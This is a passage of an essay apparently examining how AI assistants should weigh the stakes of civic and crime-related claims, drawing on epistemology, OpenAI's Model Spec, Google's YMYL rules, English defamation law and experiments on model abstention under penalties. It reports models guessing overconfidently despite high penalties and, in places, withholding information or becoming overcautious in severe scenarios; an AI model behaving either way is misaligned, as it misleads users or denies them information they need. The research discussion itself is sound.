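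People respond more consistently to stakes when researchers ask how much checking someone needs to do. In a 2012 experiment by Ángel Pinillos, participants said how many times a student must proofread an essay before he knows that it has no typos. The median answer was two when little depended on the essay and five when a lot did. Rose and colleagues point out that later researchers got the same pattern when they replaced "knows" with "believes", "guesses" or even "hopes". So the stakes seem to have changed people's views about how much the student should check, not about knowledge in particular. In *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* (2024), Porter, Barr and colleagues put both kinds of question to 17 populations in 11 countries. They concluded that people's beliefs about how much evidence knowledge requires don't match how they use the word "know".

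These experiments suggest how users will understand an assistant, though they can't settle what it ought to do. Most people will probably take "prosecutors have charged him" as a claim to knowledge by much the same standard as "the film came out in 2008". They may well expect the assistant to have checked the charge more carefully, but they are unlikely to guess that it applied a different standard of knowledge.

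### Whether a belief can wrong someone

Moral encroachment is the thesis that moral considerations can affect how much evidence a belief needs. Unlike the bank cases, it directly concerns the people a belief is about, such as the arrested man, rather than the person who holds it. Rima Basu argues in *Radical Moral Encroachment* (2019) that the standard of evidence can rise with the moral stakes. She focuses on racist beliefs that seem to have statistical support, and thinks people who hold them ignore both the risk of being mistaken and the risk of wronging someone.

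Sarah Moss's *Moral Encroachment* (2018) applies the thesis to opinions about probability, with racial profiling as the main example. This directly challenges Jeffrey, who thought a scientist could report probabilities without judging the stakes. Suppose an assistant gives the arrested man a 60% chance of facing charges, based only on the overall rate in his county. If Moss is right, good calibration may not be enough to justify saying this about him.

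Georgi Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018), defends the more traditional view that only evidence and other matters bearing on truth determine whether a belief is justified. One of her examples is the belief that a woman at a firm is probably an administrative assistant, held because most of the women there are. She agrees that there can be something morally wrong with such a belief, but argues that we can recognise this without raising the standard of evidence. In her view, we should look instead at the wider understanding of the world that the belief belongs to.

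For the 60% figure, both sides could accept an assistant describing it as a fact about the county, saying that it has found nothing about this man's case, and looking for a court record. They would disagree if the assistant had good evidence about the man, such as a detailed report from a usually reliable local paper, but no way to confirm it. Basu's view could require more evidence before the assistant believed the report, because of what a mistake would do to him. On Gardiner's view, the harm could be a reason not to repeat the report, but it would not make the evidence weaker. I find Gardiner's position more useful here because it lets an assistant keep its confidence the same whoever the claim is about, and treat the possible harm as a separate reason to be careful about what it says.

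## How an assistant can judge what is at stake in a question

An assistant can take more care over harmful errors only if it can tell which errors would be harmful. That is hard to judge from one conversation. Someone who asks when voter registration closes could lose one vote if the answer is wrong, but the assistant cannot see how many other people are asking the same question that week, or whether they are all getting the same wrong date.

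### Small losses that add up

Suppose a million voters ask an assistant for their deadline and 2% get a date that is too late. If those 20,000 people all rely on the answer, each loses one vote, and the expected loss per conversation is a fiftieth of a vote.

How much 20,000 lost votes matter depends on where they are. Spread evenly over fifty states, they come to 400 per state and would rarely change a result. But an assistant's errors tend to cluster, because it is most likely to be wrong where the rules have just changed. If one state moved its deadline and the assistant kept giving the old one, most of the lost votes could be in that state. Both sides would lose votes, so the effect on the margin would be smaller than the total. If 20,000 missing voters split 52% to 48%, the candidate they preferred would lose a net 800 votes, more than the 537 by which George W. Bush won Florida, and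 with it the presidency, in 2000.

The threshold formula implies that a large audience is a reason to check more, not to answer less. Cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% would save up to 10,000 votes, which would easily justify paying someone to phone every state's election office, even though no single conversation would justify one call.

Developers can tell more easily than their models how many people ask a question. OpenAI, for example, can count how many people ask ChatGPT about voter registration each October and pass on what it learns through training or a system prompt. A model can also partly make up for what it can't see by treating each reply as a policy. Claude's constitution recommends something similar for requests that might be harmful, which is to imagine everyone who could plausibly send the same message and choose the response that works best across all of them. For the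 registration question, the model would consider every voter in the state who might ask that week.

Suppose 300 people in the town ask whether the arrested man faces charges, and the assistant wrongly tells 5% of them that he does. Only 15 people believe something false, but one man bears nearly all the harm, and his employer or landlord may be among the 15. Counting only the people misinformed would rank this error far below the wrong deadline.

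### What OpenAI tells its models about stakes

In the "Express uncertainty" section of its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) calls for "heightened caution and more explicit expressions of uncertainty" in high-stakes situations. The model should consider how unsure it is and "the potential consequences to the user from relying on a wrong answer", which range from inconvenience or embarrassment to serious financial or physical harm.

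This definition works well for a question about medicine but badly for both civic questions. A lost vote costs the user no money and causes no injury, so its place on the scale is unclear. If the assistant wrongly reports that a neighbour faces charges, the user suffers embarrassment at most. Read literally, the clause puts the false accusation near the bottom of the scale, with the wrong film date.

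OpenAI also suggests, as a rule of thumb, expressing uncertainty whenever it would or should influence the user's behaviour. Someone who is curious about a neighbour may only repeat the answer to others. Whether the rule covers this case depends on how much weight the model gives to "should".

OpenAI takes a wider view elsewhere in the same document. Its list of risks includes inaccurate and damaging information about a person that may spread on social media. OpenAI refers back to that list in a section on factual errors, where it tells an unsure model to search, hedge or admit it has no confident answer, especially when the stakes are high. A model that had learned the whole document could therefore work out that the neighbour matters, but it would be safer to mention him in the definition.

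OpenAI classes "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction in the Spec, which a user can override just by hinting at a preference. Someone who always wants one-word answers might therefore remove the doubt from a claim about somebody else's criminal case. The section on factual errors is harder to override, because a user has to do so explicitly.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec several times. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as a question that assumes an accusation is true. A larger revision on October 29 reorganised the Spec around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of them could cover people outside the conversation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core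 Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected".

The broader wording may not change much in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and effect. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A worked example about an unconfirmed criminal charge would probably help the arrested man more than a general commitment to care.

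### How search engines, broadcasters and courts grade stakes

Google has graded subjects by their stakes for more than a decade. It pays contractors, about 16,000 in 2023, to rate samples of web pages, and uses the ratings as feedback on its search engine. Google (2025) tells these raters to apply very high standards to "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) topics, which could significantly affect people's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. The harm may fall on the reader, on people the reader affects, or on groups and society as a whole. Unlike OpenAI's definition, this one plainly covers harm to a neighbour or to the electorate.

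One type of "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) topic in Google's guidelines covers government, civics and society. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* records that Google previously defined this type as topics that could harm groups of people, issues of public interest or trust in public institutions. In September 2025, Google explicitly added election and voting information. Google also lists "who can vote" alongside heart attack symptoms as a topic where even mild inaccuracies could cause significant harm.

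Rijo (2026) says in *Explaining YMYL* that the label adds no separate score but makes raters apply stricter standards when they give the existing ones. They judge accuracy by agreement with expert consensus, and they give a page the lowest rating if its creator clearly lacks expertise. So when the stakes are higher, Google mainly asks for better sources and does not ask authors to sound less sure.

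For unclear cases, Google suggests asking whether a careful person would consult experts to avoid harm, or whether most people would be content to ask their friends. This test works for the film and the deadline but poorly for the arrest, because people happily ask their friends whether a neighbour faces charges, which is how false rumours spread. Google's car accident example has the same weakness. Google classes news about the accident as only possibly YMYL because small inaccuracies are unlikely to cause further harm. That is true of a mistake about how many cars were involved, but not of a mistake about which driver was drunk.

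The BBC's Editorial Guidelines set a standard of "due accuracy". "Due" means adequate and appropriate to the programme, given its subject, its type, what the audience expects and any signs that shape those expectations. The BBC therefore does not hold a comedy to the standard of a news bulletin. This works because viewers know which one they are watching. An assistant's users have no such signs, because it answers questions about films and criminal charges in the same window and much the same voice.

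English judges have graded how much is at stake in individual statements. Albert Reynolds, a former Irish prime minister, sued Times Newspapers over a *Sunday Times* article that he said accused him of misleading parliament. In 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a newspaper could have a defence for a story it could not prove true if the public interest justified publishing it. Lord Nicholls listed ten factors for judges to consider, starting with the seriousness of the allegation. The more serious the charge, he wrote, "the more the public is misinformed and the individual harmed" if it is false.

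Several of the other factors have counterparts in the threshold formula. The seriousness of the allegation corresponds to c, the harm of a wrong answer. Lord Nicholls also asked how far the subject was a matter of public concern, which resembles b, the benefit of a right answer, and how urgent the story was, which resembles r, the harm of silence. Other factors concerned checking: who the source was, what the journalist did to verify the story, and whether the paper asked the accused person for comment. Poor checking was harder to excuse when the allegation was serious, though a serious allegation could still be published. The *Sunday Times* had left out the explanation that Reynolds gave to parliament, and it lost.

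In England and Wales, the Defamation Act 2013 replaced the Reynolds defence with one that requires a publisher to show that the statement concerned a matter of public interest, and that it reasonably believed publishing was in the public interest. In *Serafin v Malkiewicz* (2020), the Supreme Court warned judges against using Lord Nicholls's factors as a checklist, but accepted that some could still be relevant to whether the belief was reasonable. The Act also requires anyone who sues to show that the statement caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. Judges therefore still consider how serious an allegation is, but with more discretion than a checklist would allow.

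### Grading the topic or grading the claim

Google has also moved away from a list, though not as far. Rijo reports that its first published definition of YMYL covered any page used for a payment, which included most online shops. Later versions listed subjects, including news, shopping, health, and "civics, government and law". In 2022, according to Search Engine Land (2022), Google redefined YMYL by the harm that content could do to individuals or society. But it still grades whole topics, and most questions about a topic may be much less serious than its label suggests.

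Questions on the same topic can have different stakes, depending on how much harm a wrong answer could do and how easily people can check it. Entertainment is the usual example of a low-stakes topic, and Google uses music award winners to show raters what is not YMYL. A film's release year is low-stakes because a wrong year injures nobody and anyone can look it up. But wrongly saying that an actor has died could distress the actor's family before anyone corrects it, and could cost investors money if the actor is central to a company's plans. In politics, giving the wrong founding year for a party will do little more than put an error in someone's essay.

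A rule based on topics makes an assistant too cautious about some questions and not cautious enough about others. Suppose an assistant needs 90% confidence to answer questions about politics but only 50% for entertainment, and it is 80% sure of every answer and right 80% of the time. If 900 of its 1,000 politics questions are as harmless as when a party was founded, it withholds 720 correct answers to them for no good reason. If 20 of its 1,000 entertainment questions are about deaths or alleged crimes, it answers all 20 and gets four wrong.

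Google sometimes sets different standards for pages on the same topic, depending on what they assert. Rijo notes that Google's raters may accept a forum thread in which patients describe coping with liver cancer treatment, but should expect expertise for claims about treatment options or life expectancy.

Grading by claim is difficult because the assistant doesn't know what it will claim until it has drafted an answer. This matters for questions like the one about the criminal charge, where a wrong yes does more harm than a wrong no. The assistant could grade twice. When the question arrives, it would consider how bad the worst plausible wrong answer would be, and use that to decide whether to search. After drafting an answer, it would decide which of its claims it had enough evidence to state.

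Topic labels are still useful because they take little effort to apply and are easy to inspect. Anyone can read a list of sensitive subjects and object to an entry, whereas millions of judgements about individual claims are much harder to review. A developer might reasonably have the assistant search automatically when a question is about a topic such as voting. But the absence of a label does not prove that a claim is harmless.

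### Features an assistant could look for

Five features are better guides than a claim's topic to what is at stake or how to respond. The table applies them to a wrong answer of each kind.

| Wrong answer about | People affected | Can anyone undo the harm? | Time left to correct it | Named person harmed | Official source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A film's release year | Few, and slightly | Yes | Plenty | No | Often the studio |
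| A party's founding year | Few, and slightly | Yes | Plenty | No | Usually the party |
| An actor's death | Family, colleagues, fans | Mostly | Hours, before it spreads | Yes | Family or agent |
| A criminal charge | One man, severely | Only partly | Little, once people repeat it | Yes | Court records |
| A registration deadline | Possibly thousands | Often not, once it passes | Until the real deadline | No | State election office |

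These features call for different kinds of caution, so an assistant should not simply combine them into a single score. The number of people affected mainly strengthens the case for checking, whereas harm to a named person raises how confident the assistant should be before answering, because it makes an error worse without making a right answer more useful.

Whether an error can be undone can depend on local rules. A voter who misses the registration deadline in a state with same-day registration can still register at the polls, if someone tells them they can, but a voter elsewhere may have to wait for the next election. It also depends on whether a correction would reach the people who saw the error. A newspaper can print a correction for the same readers, but an assistant usually can't contact someone who closed the conversation last week, so even an error that is easy to correct may stay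 uncorrected.

A wrong answer and no answer can both do more harm when a deadline is near. A voter who is given the wrong date in March for an October registration deadline has months to come across the right one. On the day before registration closes, a wrong date may keep the voter from voting, but so may a reply that gives no date. When a question is urgent, an assistant should therefore search for the answer immediately rather than withhold one.

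An official source changes what the assistant can reasonably do about the stakes, though not the stakes themselves. If the state's election office publishes the deadline, the assistant has little excuse for giving one from memory. A court's records may be incomplete, slow to update or closed to the public, so a missing entry is weak evidence that prosecutors have not charged someone.

The person's public role matters too. Suppose the arrested man is the mayor. A false report could hurt him as badly as it would hurt a private citizen, but a true one is much more useful to the town, which may soon vote on whether to keep him. If an assistant raised c (the harm from a false report) but ignored b (the benefit of a true one), it would give the most powerful people the most protection from accurate reporting.

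### The power to decide what is serious

This last point leads to an objection to the whole approach, which is that whoever grades the stakes exercises political power. Google's civic category includes topics that could damage trust in public institutions. But a true report that an election office lost a box of ballots will also damage trust. If an assistant counted every loss of trust as a harm, it would demand more evidence for criticism of the office than for praise. Similarly, a developer could shield one party's politicians without publishing anything false, by treating accusations against them as especially serious and requiring more evidence for them.

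OpenAI sees a related danger in a model that privately decides what people really want, or what society should choose. Such a model, it says in a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the October 2026 Spec, "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". OpenAI has also told its models not to avoid a topic merely because it is controversial. Yet a developer that refuses to grade stakes is still making a judgement, because giving every error the same weight treats a false accusation as no worse than a wrong film date.

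One way companies can respond is to publish their criteria. Google keeps a public log of changes to its guidelines for raters, and OpenAI has put the Model Spec into the public domain, so anyone can read, criticise or adapt it. This lets outsiders see the rules but not how a company applies them. Rijo reports that internal Google documents leaked in 2024 contained separate scores for health and news, each produced by software that detects YMYL topics. Publishers had been able to read the definition of YMYL for years without knowing how Google's systems graded their pages.

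Outside review could help check whether an assistant judges stakes fairly. At present, Google alone defines its category of high-stakes topics, and its raters only apply it. In English defamation law, by contrast, judges explain publicly why they treated an allegation as serious, higher courts can overrule them, and Parliament can replace the test, as it did in 2013. Courts are far too slow to review an assistant's answers one by one, but independent reviewers could check samples. They could give an assistant the same accusation with the same evidence, change only the politician's party, and see whether it demands more proof for one side.

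Letting users set the standard of evidence, like Jeffrey's proposal, works better for questions about the deadline than for questions about the charge. A voter should be able to get a quick guess about the deadline if they understand that it is a guess. But the arrested man has not agreed to let a curious neighbour lower the standard of evidence. The neighbour could still have the right to see what the assistant found and to ask why it treated the claim as serious, which would make a biased grade easier to notice and challenge.

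## Whether current models respond to stated stakes

An assistant that followed the threshold formula would require more confidence before answering as the penalty for errors rose. To test whether language models do this, researchers have told them the penalty for a mistake, asked them quiz questions and counted how often they abstained. In some experiments the models abstain more as the penalty rises, but in others their abstention rate barely changes. Even the models that adjust tend to answer too often when the penalty is high.

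### A threshold in the prompt

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess when unsure because training and testing reward guessing over admitting doubt. The later version proposes "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule next to each test question, including the credit for abstaining and the confidence threshold it implies. The model can then guess freely on one test and hold back on another, as students do.

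Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions, using thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. They report that the models abstained more as the threshold rose "in all cases but one". At the 50% threshold, where each wrong answer cancels out a right one, stating the scoring rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The other two models gained less.

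None of the four models responded enough. At the 75% and 90% thresholds, they all scored worse than a program that never answers. A model scores that badly at 90% only if it is right on fewer than nine in ten of the questions it chooses to answer. It may have ignored the threshold, or followed it while being far too confident, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

A blunter instruction had a much larger effect on a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. It left 63.2% of the questions unanswered when given no scoring rule, but 1.5% when told that only correct answers earned credit and that it should guess if unsure. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions, and its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so most of its earlier abstentions were sensible. Models can evidently change how often they abstain when told to,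 but abstaining by the right amount for an intermediate penalty is harder.

### Large penalties and little change

Wang and colleagues tried a much wider range of penalties for wrong answers, from 0.1 to 100 times the value of a right answer, in a test called RiskEval. They used three standard sets of questions: GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields). At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Yet the models abstained about as often at high penalties as at low ones.

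The models' stated confidence also hardly changed. This is appropriate, because a penalty makes a mistake more serious but not more likely. However, the models failed to set a higher confidence threshold for answering, as they should have.

Wang and colleagues measure this with policy consistency, the share of a model's decisions that agree with the best decision given its stated confidence. Suppose a model is 80% confident about both the film's release year and the criminal charge, and answers both questions. If the penalty is 1 for the film and 9 for the charge, the thresholds are 50% and 90%, so answering is consistent for the film but not for the charge. A model that always answers can therefore have high policy consistency at low penalties even if the penalties don't affect its decisions. The results fit this pattern, with high consistency for penalties up to 5 and a sharp drop from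 10 upwards. At those higher penalties, GPT-5-mini's policy consistency was only 26% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

The researchers then kept each model's answers and stated confidence, but applied the threshold themselves instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. The scores below are averages for penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, scaled so that never answering scores 0 and getting everything wrong scores close to −1.

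| Model | Score when the model decides | Score when the threshold decides |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | −0.610 | −0.033 |

All ten models in this test improved, so their stated confidence contained useful information that they had not used. But all ten still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Overconfidence explains much of this. GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 67%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 58 percentage points.

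Wang and colleagues also tried telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer. It made almost no difference.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found much the same in 11 of the most capable models available at the time. They set penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 points for wrong answers to school mathematics, medical exam and graduate-level science questions. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. A model that answers everything and is wrong 10% of the time loses an average of 9.1 points per question when the penalty is 100. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did no better, and some were among the least responsive to the penalties.

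Near-zero abstention is sometimes correct. A model that gets 95% of school mathematics questions right, and can't tell which ones it will miss, should answer them all when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 5. At a penalty of 100 it should answer none, so still answering nearly all of them is much stronger evidence of a fault.

Mohamadi and colleagues blame a common form of training that gives a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining to answer, so guessing can only help. The benchmarks that developers compete on have the same flaw. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential ones and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. The penalty experiments don't prove that training is the cause, but Mohamadi and colleagues did get smaller models to abstain more by penalising errors during training.

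### When wording matters more than the penalty

A model may abstain more because the prompt makes abstaining look normal, whatever the penalty. Moon separated the effect of the prompt's wording from that of the penalty in 12 versions of four small downloadable models. With Kalai and colleagues' rule set at 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention, by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

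Anyone who saw only the jump from 20% to 91% might think the models had learned to respect the threshold. Yet the same line also raised abstention from 4% to 54% when the prompt contained no scoring rule at all. Other changes in wording had large effects too:

| Wording of the prompt, at a 75% threshold unless stated | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Original rule | 20% |
| Rule restated as points lost for errors | 24% |
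| Two paraphrases of the rule | 35% and 10% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| Original rule plus the "I abstain" line | 91% |

Models that already abstain on more than 90% of questions have little room to abstain more, but Moon also tested four others that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line in place. Raising the threshold increased their abstention rates by at most 3.4 percentage points.

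Moon also checked whether each model's decisions were consistent across thresholds. Under this monotonicity check, a model that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at every higher one. Suppose a model declines to give a registration deadline when the threshold is 75% but gives it when the threshold is 90%. Declining implies that it is no more than 75% sure, and answering implies that it is more than 90% sure, so if its confidence stays the same, at least one decision must be wrong.

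| At 50% | At 75% | At 90% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Answer | Abstain | Pass |
| Answer | Abstain | Answer | Fail |
| Answer | Answer | Answer | Pass |
| Abstain | Abstain | Abstain | Pass |

Without the "I abstain" line, the models failed the check on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one version failed on 40%. With the line, they failed on at most 7.6%, but a model that abstains on nearly everything has few chances to fail. A model can pass without responding to the threshold at all, so passing is only a minimum requirement. Failing is more informative, though Moon notes that a model might also fail because the threshold changes its confidence or because its decisions are partly random.

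The models may have been able to apply the threshold but unable to judge their own confidence. To test this, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it. If the probability is 80%, a model should give the answer at a 50% threshold and withhold it at 90%. On a scale where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, followed the rule to some extent, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But on ordinary questions, where these two had to judge their own confidence, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

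Moon's models are much smaller than the ones behind popular assistants, which may affect the results. On questions similar to those that Kalai and colleagues used, they also scored worse at 75% and 90% than they would have by never answering. But unlike the four frontier models, none of them clearly abstained more at 90% than at 75%.

Two other experiments suggest that models respond to how a prompt presents abstention. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) used multiple-choice questions with the right option removed and compared several ways of telling models they could abstain. Moon reports that the instruction affected abstention more than the size of the penalty did. However, a right answer earned 4 points and a wrong one lost at most 2, so the confidence threshold for answering ranged only from 11% to 33%. This gave the models much less reason to react to the penalty than RiskEval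 did.

*I-CALM* (2026) combined stated payoffs with advice to be truthful and humble and a request for the model's confidence. This reduced the share of false answers among those the models gave. Moon reports that the models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors, although either can produce the same threshold. Prompt writers may therefore get more caution by making "I don't know" an attractive reply than by warning about mistakes. But Moon's results suggest that this could easily make assistants too cautious, and on the wrong questions.

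### Why the experiments disagree

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) found that six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, responded slightly to stated stakes. On graduate-level science questions where a wrong answer lost 8 points, telling the models the scoring rule improved their average score from −3.66 to −3.47 points per question. When a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, the models should never have answered, but they declined only 6–42% of the questions. When the researchers offered the same bet as a gambling game with no question to answer, the models declined 93–99% of the time.

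The models could weigh gains against losses, but mostly failed to do so while also answering a question and judging their own confidence. Wu and colleagues got better results with three separate requests: answer the question, estimate confidence, then decide whether to give the answer. With the penalty at 8, this raised the average science score to −1.31, and GPT-4o's score rose from −3.21 to −0.05. Listing the three steps in a single prompt did not reliably help. Splitting the task slightly reduced scores when the penalty for errors was low enough to make even a random guess worthwhile.

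In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found a clearer response. They told models to answer four-option questions only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but did not follow it precisely. Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, even a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so it should have answered them all.

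Gemma 3 27B's result depended heavily on the prompt. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a 100% threshold. They also excluded Llama 3.1 70B from their analysis because it had abstained on only 4% of questions in an earlier stage. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that some models can follow a threshold than that models usually do.

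Kumaran and colleagues also provide good evidence that confidence affects which questions a model skips. They identified patterns in Gemma's internal activity associated with high and low confidence, then added those patterns while it answered new questions. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time when pushed most strongly towards high confidence.

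A model can use its confidence to decide whether to answer without adjusting to the stakes, so this need not contradict RiskEval. When Kumaran and colleagues urged GPT-4o to be careful and gave it no threshold, it behaved roughly as if it needed 77% confidence to answer. An assistant that always used that cut-off would rightly skip the questions it was least sure of, but it would apply the same standard to a film's release year and a criminal charge.

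| Experiment | Models | Stakes stated as | Abstention as the stakes rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | Four frontier models from 2025 | Threshold and credit for abstaining | Rose, but not enough |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Four large models | Confidence level | Rose clearly, but imprecisely |
| Wu and colleagues | Six models from 2024 | Points for each outcome | Rose slightly |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten models of various sizes | Penalty | Barely changed |
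| Mohamadi and colleagues | 11 frontier models | Penalty | Barely changed |
| Moon | Small open models | Threshold and credit for abstaining | Barely changed or fell |

The way the prompts stated the stakes may explain part of the difference. Kalai's and Kumaran's teams gave the models a threshold, whereas Wang's and Mohamadi's teams gave a penalty and left the models to work out the threshold. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that models have trouble with such extra steps. But this can't explain all of the difference, because Kalai and colleagues saw similar performance in a small trial that stated penalties instead, and the models Moon tested did not respond to a threshold that the prompt spelled out.

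The alternative to answering also varied. In Kumaran and colleagues' threshold test, abstaining meant asking an all-knowing model for help, which may look better than giving up. An assistant that can search the web or link to an election office has a somewhat similar option.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as responding to the stakes. If a model's abstention rate rises from 10% to 20% when it should reach 80%, the model has responded but still answers most of the questions it should skip. Kalai and colleagues' models did well at adjusting to the stakes but badly at making the right decision.

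None of these six experiments included the leading models of late 2026. Kalai and colleagues ran theirs in February, and Moon's November paper covers only small models. Newer models may be better at combining the steps that GPT-4o failed to combine. They also have more knowledge, so they need to abstain less often. It is still unclear whether they adjust properly to a penalty.

### Stakes that nobody states

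Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. Someone who asks whether a neighbour faces charges won't add that a wrong answer would do nine times as much harm as a right one would do good. An assistant has to judge for itself how serious a mistake would be, and the penalty experiments don't test whether it can.

Quiz scores could therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it is. A model might follow a 90% threshold when the prompt states it, but fail to recognize that an accusation of fraud calls for a similar threshold. Another might ignore numerical penalties and still be careful about elections, because its training included many examples of careful answers about voting.

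The experiments also measure only whether a model answers, but for many civic questions, higher stakes are mainly a reason to check more. If an assistant searched the court's records before discussing the charge, and then answered as often as it does when stakes are low, it would look unresponsive to the stakes in a test like RiskEval even though it had done the right thing.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that testers could keep the scoring rule hidden and penalise each error according to its real harm. Inventing a meaning for an acronym, for instance, would incur a smaller penalty than overstating how many people a lift can carry. This would test whether a model can recognise serious errors, but the testers would first have to agree on how serious each one is. A developer who applied the threshold outside the model, as Wang and colleagues did, would face the same problem.

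A few researchers have changed the topic or severity of a scenario and left the model to infer the stakes. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions and asked them to describe how likely each was, on a scale from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". It presented the same numbers as forecasts about floods, cancer, severe drug reactions, gambling, restaurants and trips to see the northern lights. If "likely" has a fixed meaning, a model should use it for the same numbers in every setting.

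Even when the evidence was identical, the setting could change how consistently the models chose their words and how well stronger words matched higher probabilities. The setting mattered less when the researchers supplied summary figures instead of raw samples. The scores measure whether the words were in the right order, not how guarded they were, so they don't show that the models were more careful about floods than restaurants. Floods were also the only high-stakes setting that endangered a whole population.

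Severity can also make models less informative. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a finding by Jackson and colleagues (2025) that models were less likely to explain a probability when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. The models were responding to unstated stakes, but probably unhelpfully, since people facing a serious risk have more use for the probability. If assistants did the same with civic questions, someone who asked in a panic whether prosecutors had charged their brother could learn less than a curious neighbour.

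## Hedging and attribution, with crime reporting as the test

An assistant's internal confidence, the words it chooses and the probability a reader takes from those words can all differ. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models' hedges often don't match their internal confidence and can mean something different to readers. If an assistant says prosecutors have "probably" charged a man, it could be 60% sure while a neighbour takes the word to mean 85%.

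### How readers decode a hedge

People disagreed about what such words meant long before chatbots existed. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds this disagreement into its measure of confidence. It represents a hedged sentence by a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The mean, α/(α + β), is the probability that readers take from the sentence on average, and a larger sum α + β means that they agree more closely. With α = 8 and β = 2, the average is 80% and most readers are fairly close to it. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the average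 is still 80%, but many readers treat the claim as almost certain and a few as almost certainly false.

The researchers then score a sentence by how much the truth would surprise its readers:

surprise = (α + β) × (change in the curve after readers learn whether the claim is true)

They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two distributions. One group of wrong answers sounded 81% sure on average, with close agreement between readers, and scored 2.93. Another group sounded 66% sure, with little agreement, and scored 0.49. So a clear, confident falsehood does far worse on this measure than a vague one, although part of the gap is because the first group also sounded surer.

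The researchers had language models score each phrase in their list of hedges. The list therefore shows how models interpret hedges, and human readers may interpret them differently.

### How well models' hedges track their accuracy

Liu and colleagues (2025), cited in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, measured how often several models' answers were right when they contained a given phrase. The rates held steady on similar questions but shifted when the questions came from a different dataset. A user who learns from film trivia how far to trust an assistant's "I think" may therefore misjudge what it means in an answer about an arrest.

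Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested a simpler skill, putting given numbers into words, by giving models simulated forecasts. The models had to say how likely each event was and, based on the amount of evidence, how certain the forecast was. They usually gave the same phrase for the same numbers, but they sometimes used a stronger phrase for a lower probability. They were much worse at describing certainty, and supplying the exact figures did not solve the problem. Six of the nine models were small, so the leading assistants may do better.

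The difference between likelihood and certainty matters in crime reporting. An assistant might estimate a 60% chance that a man will face charges because 60% of local arrests lead to charges, or because two reports about his case conflict. If it writes only "probably", readers can't tell which reason it had.

Yeh and colleagues also offer a way to correct a model's hedges after it has written an answer. Their system estimates how sure the answer sounds, adjusts that figure using questions with known answers, looks up phrases that match the new figure, and has a model rewrite the answer with them. The adjustment is called Platt scaling:

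new log-odds = w × old log-odds + b

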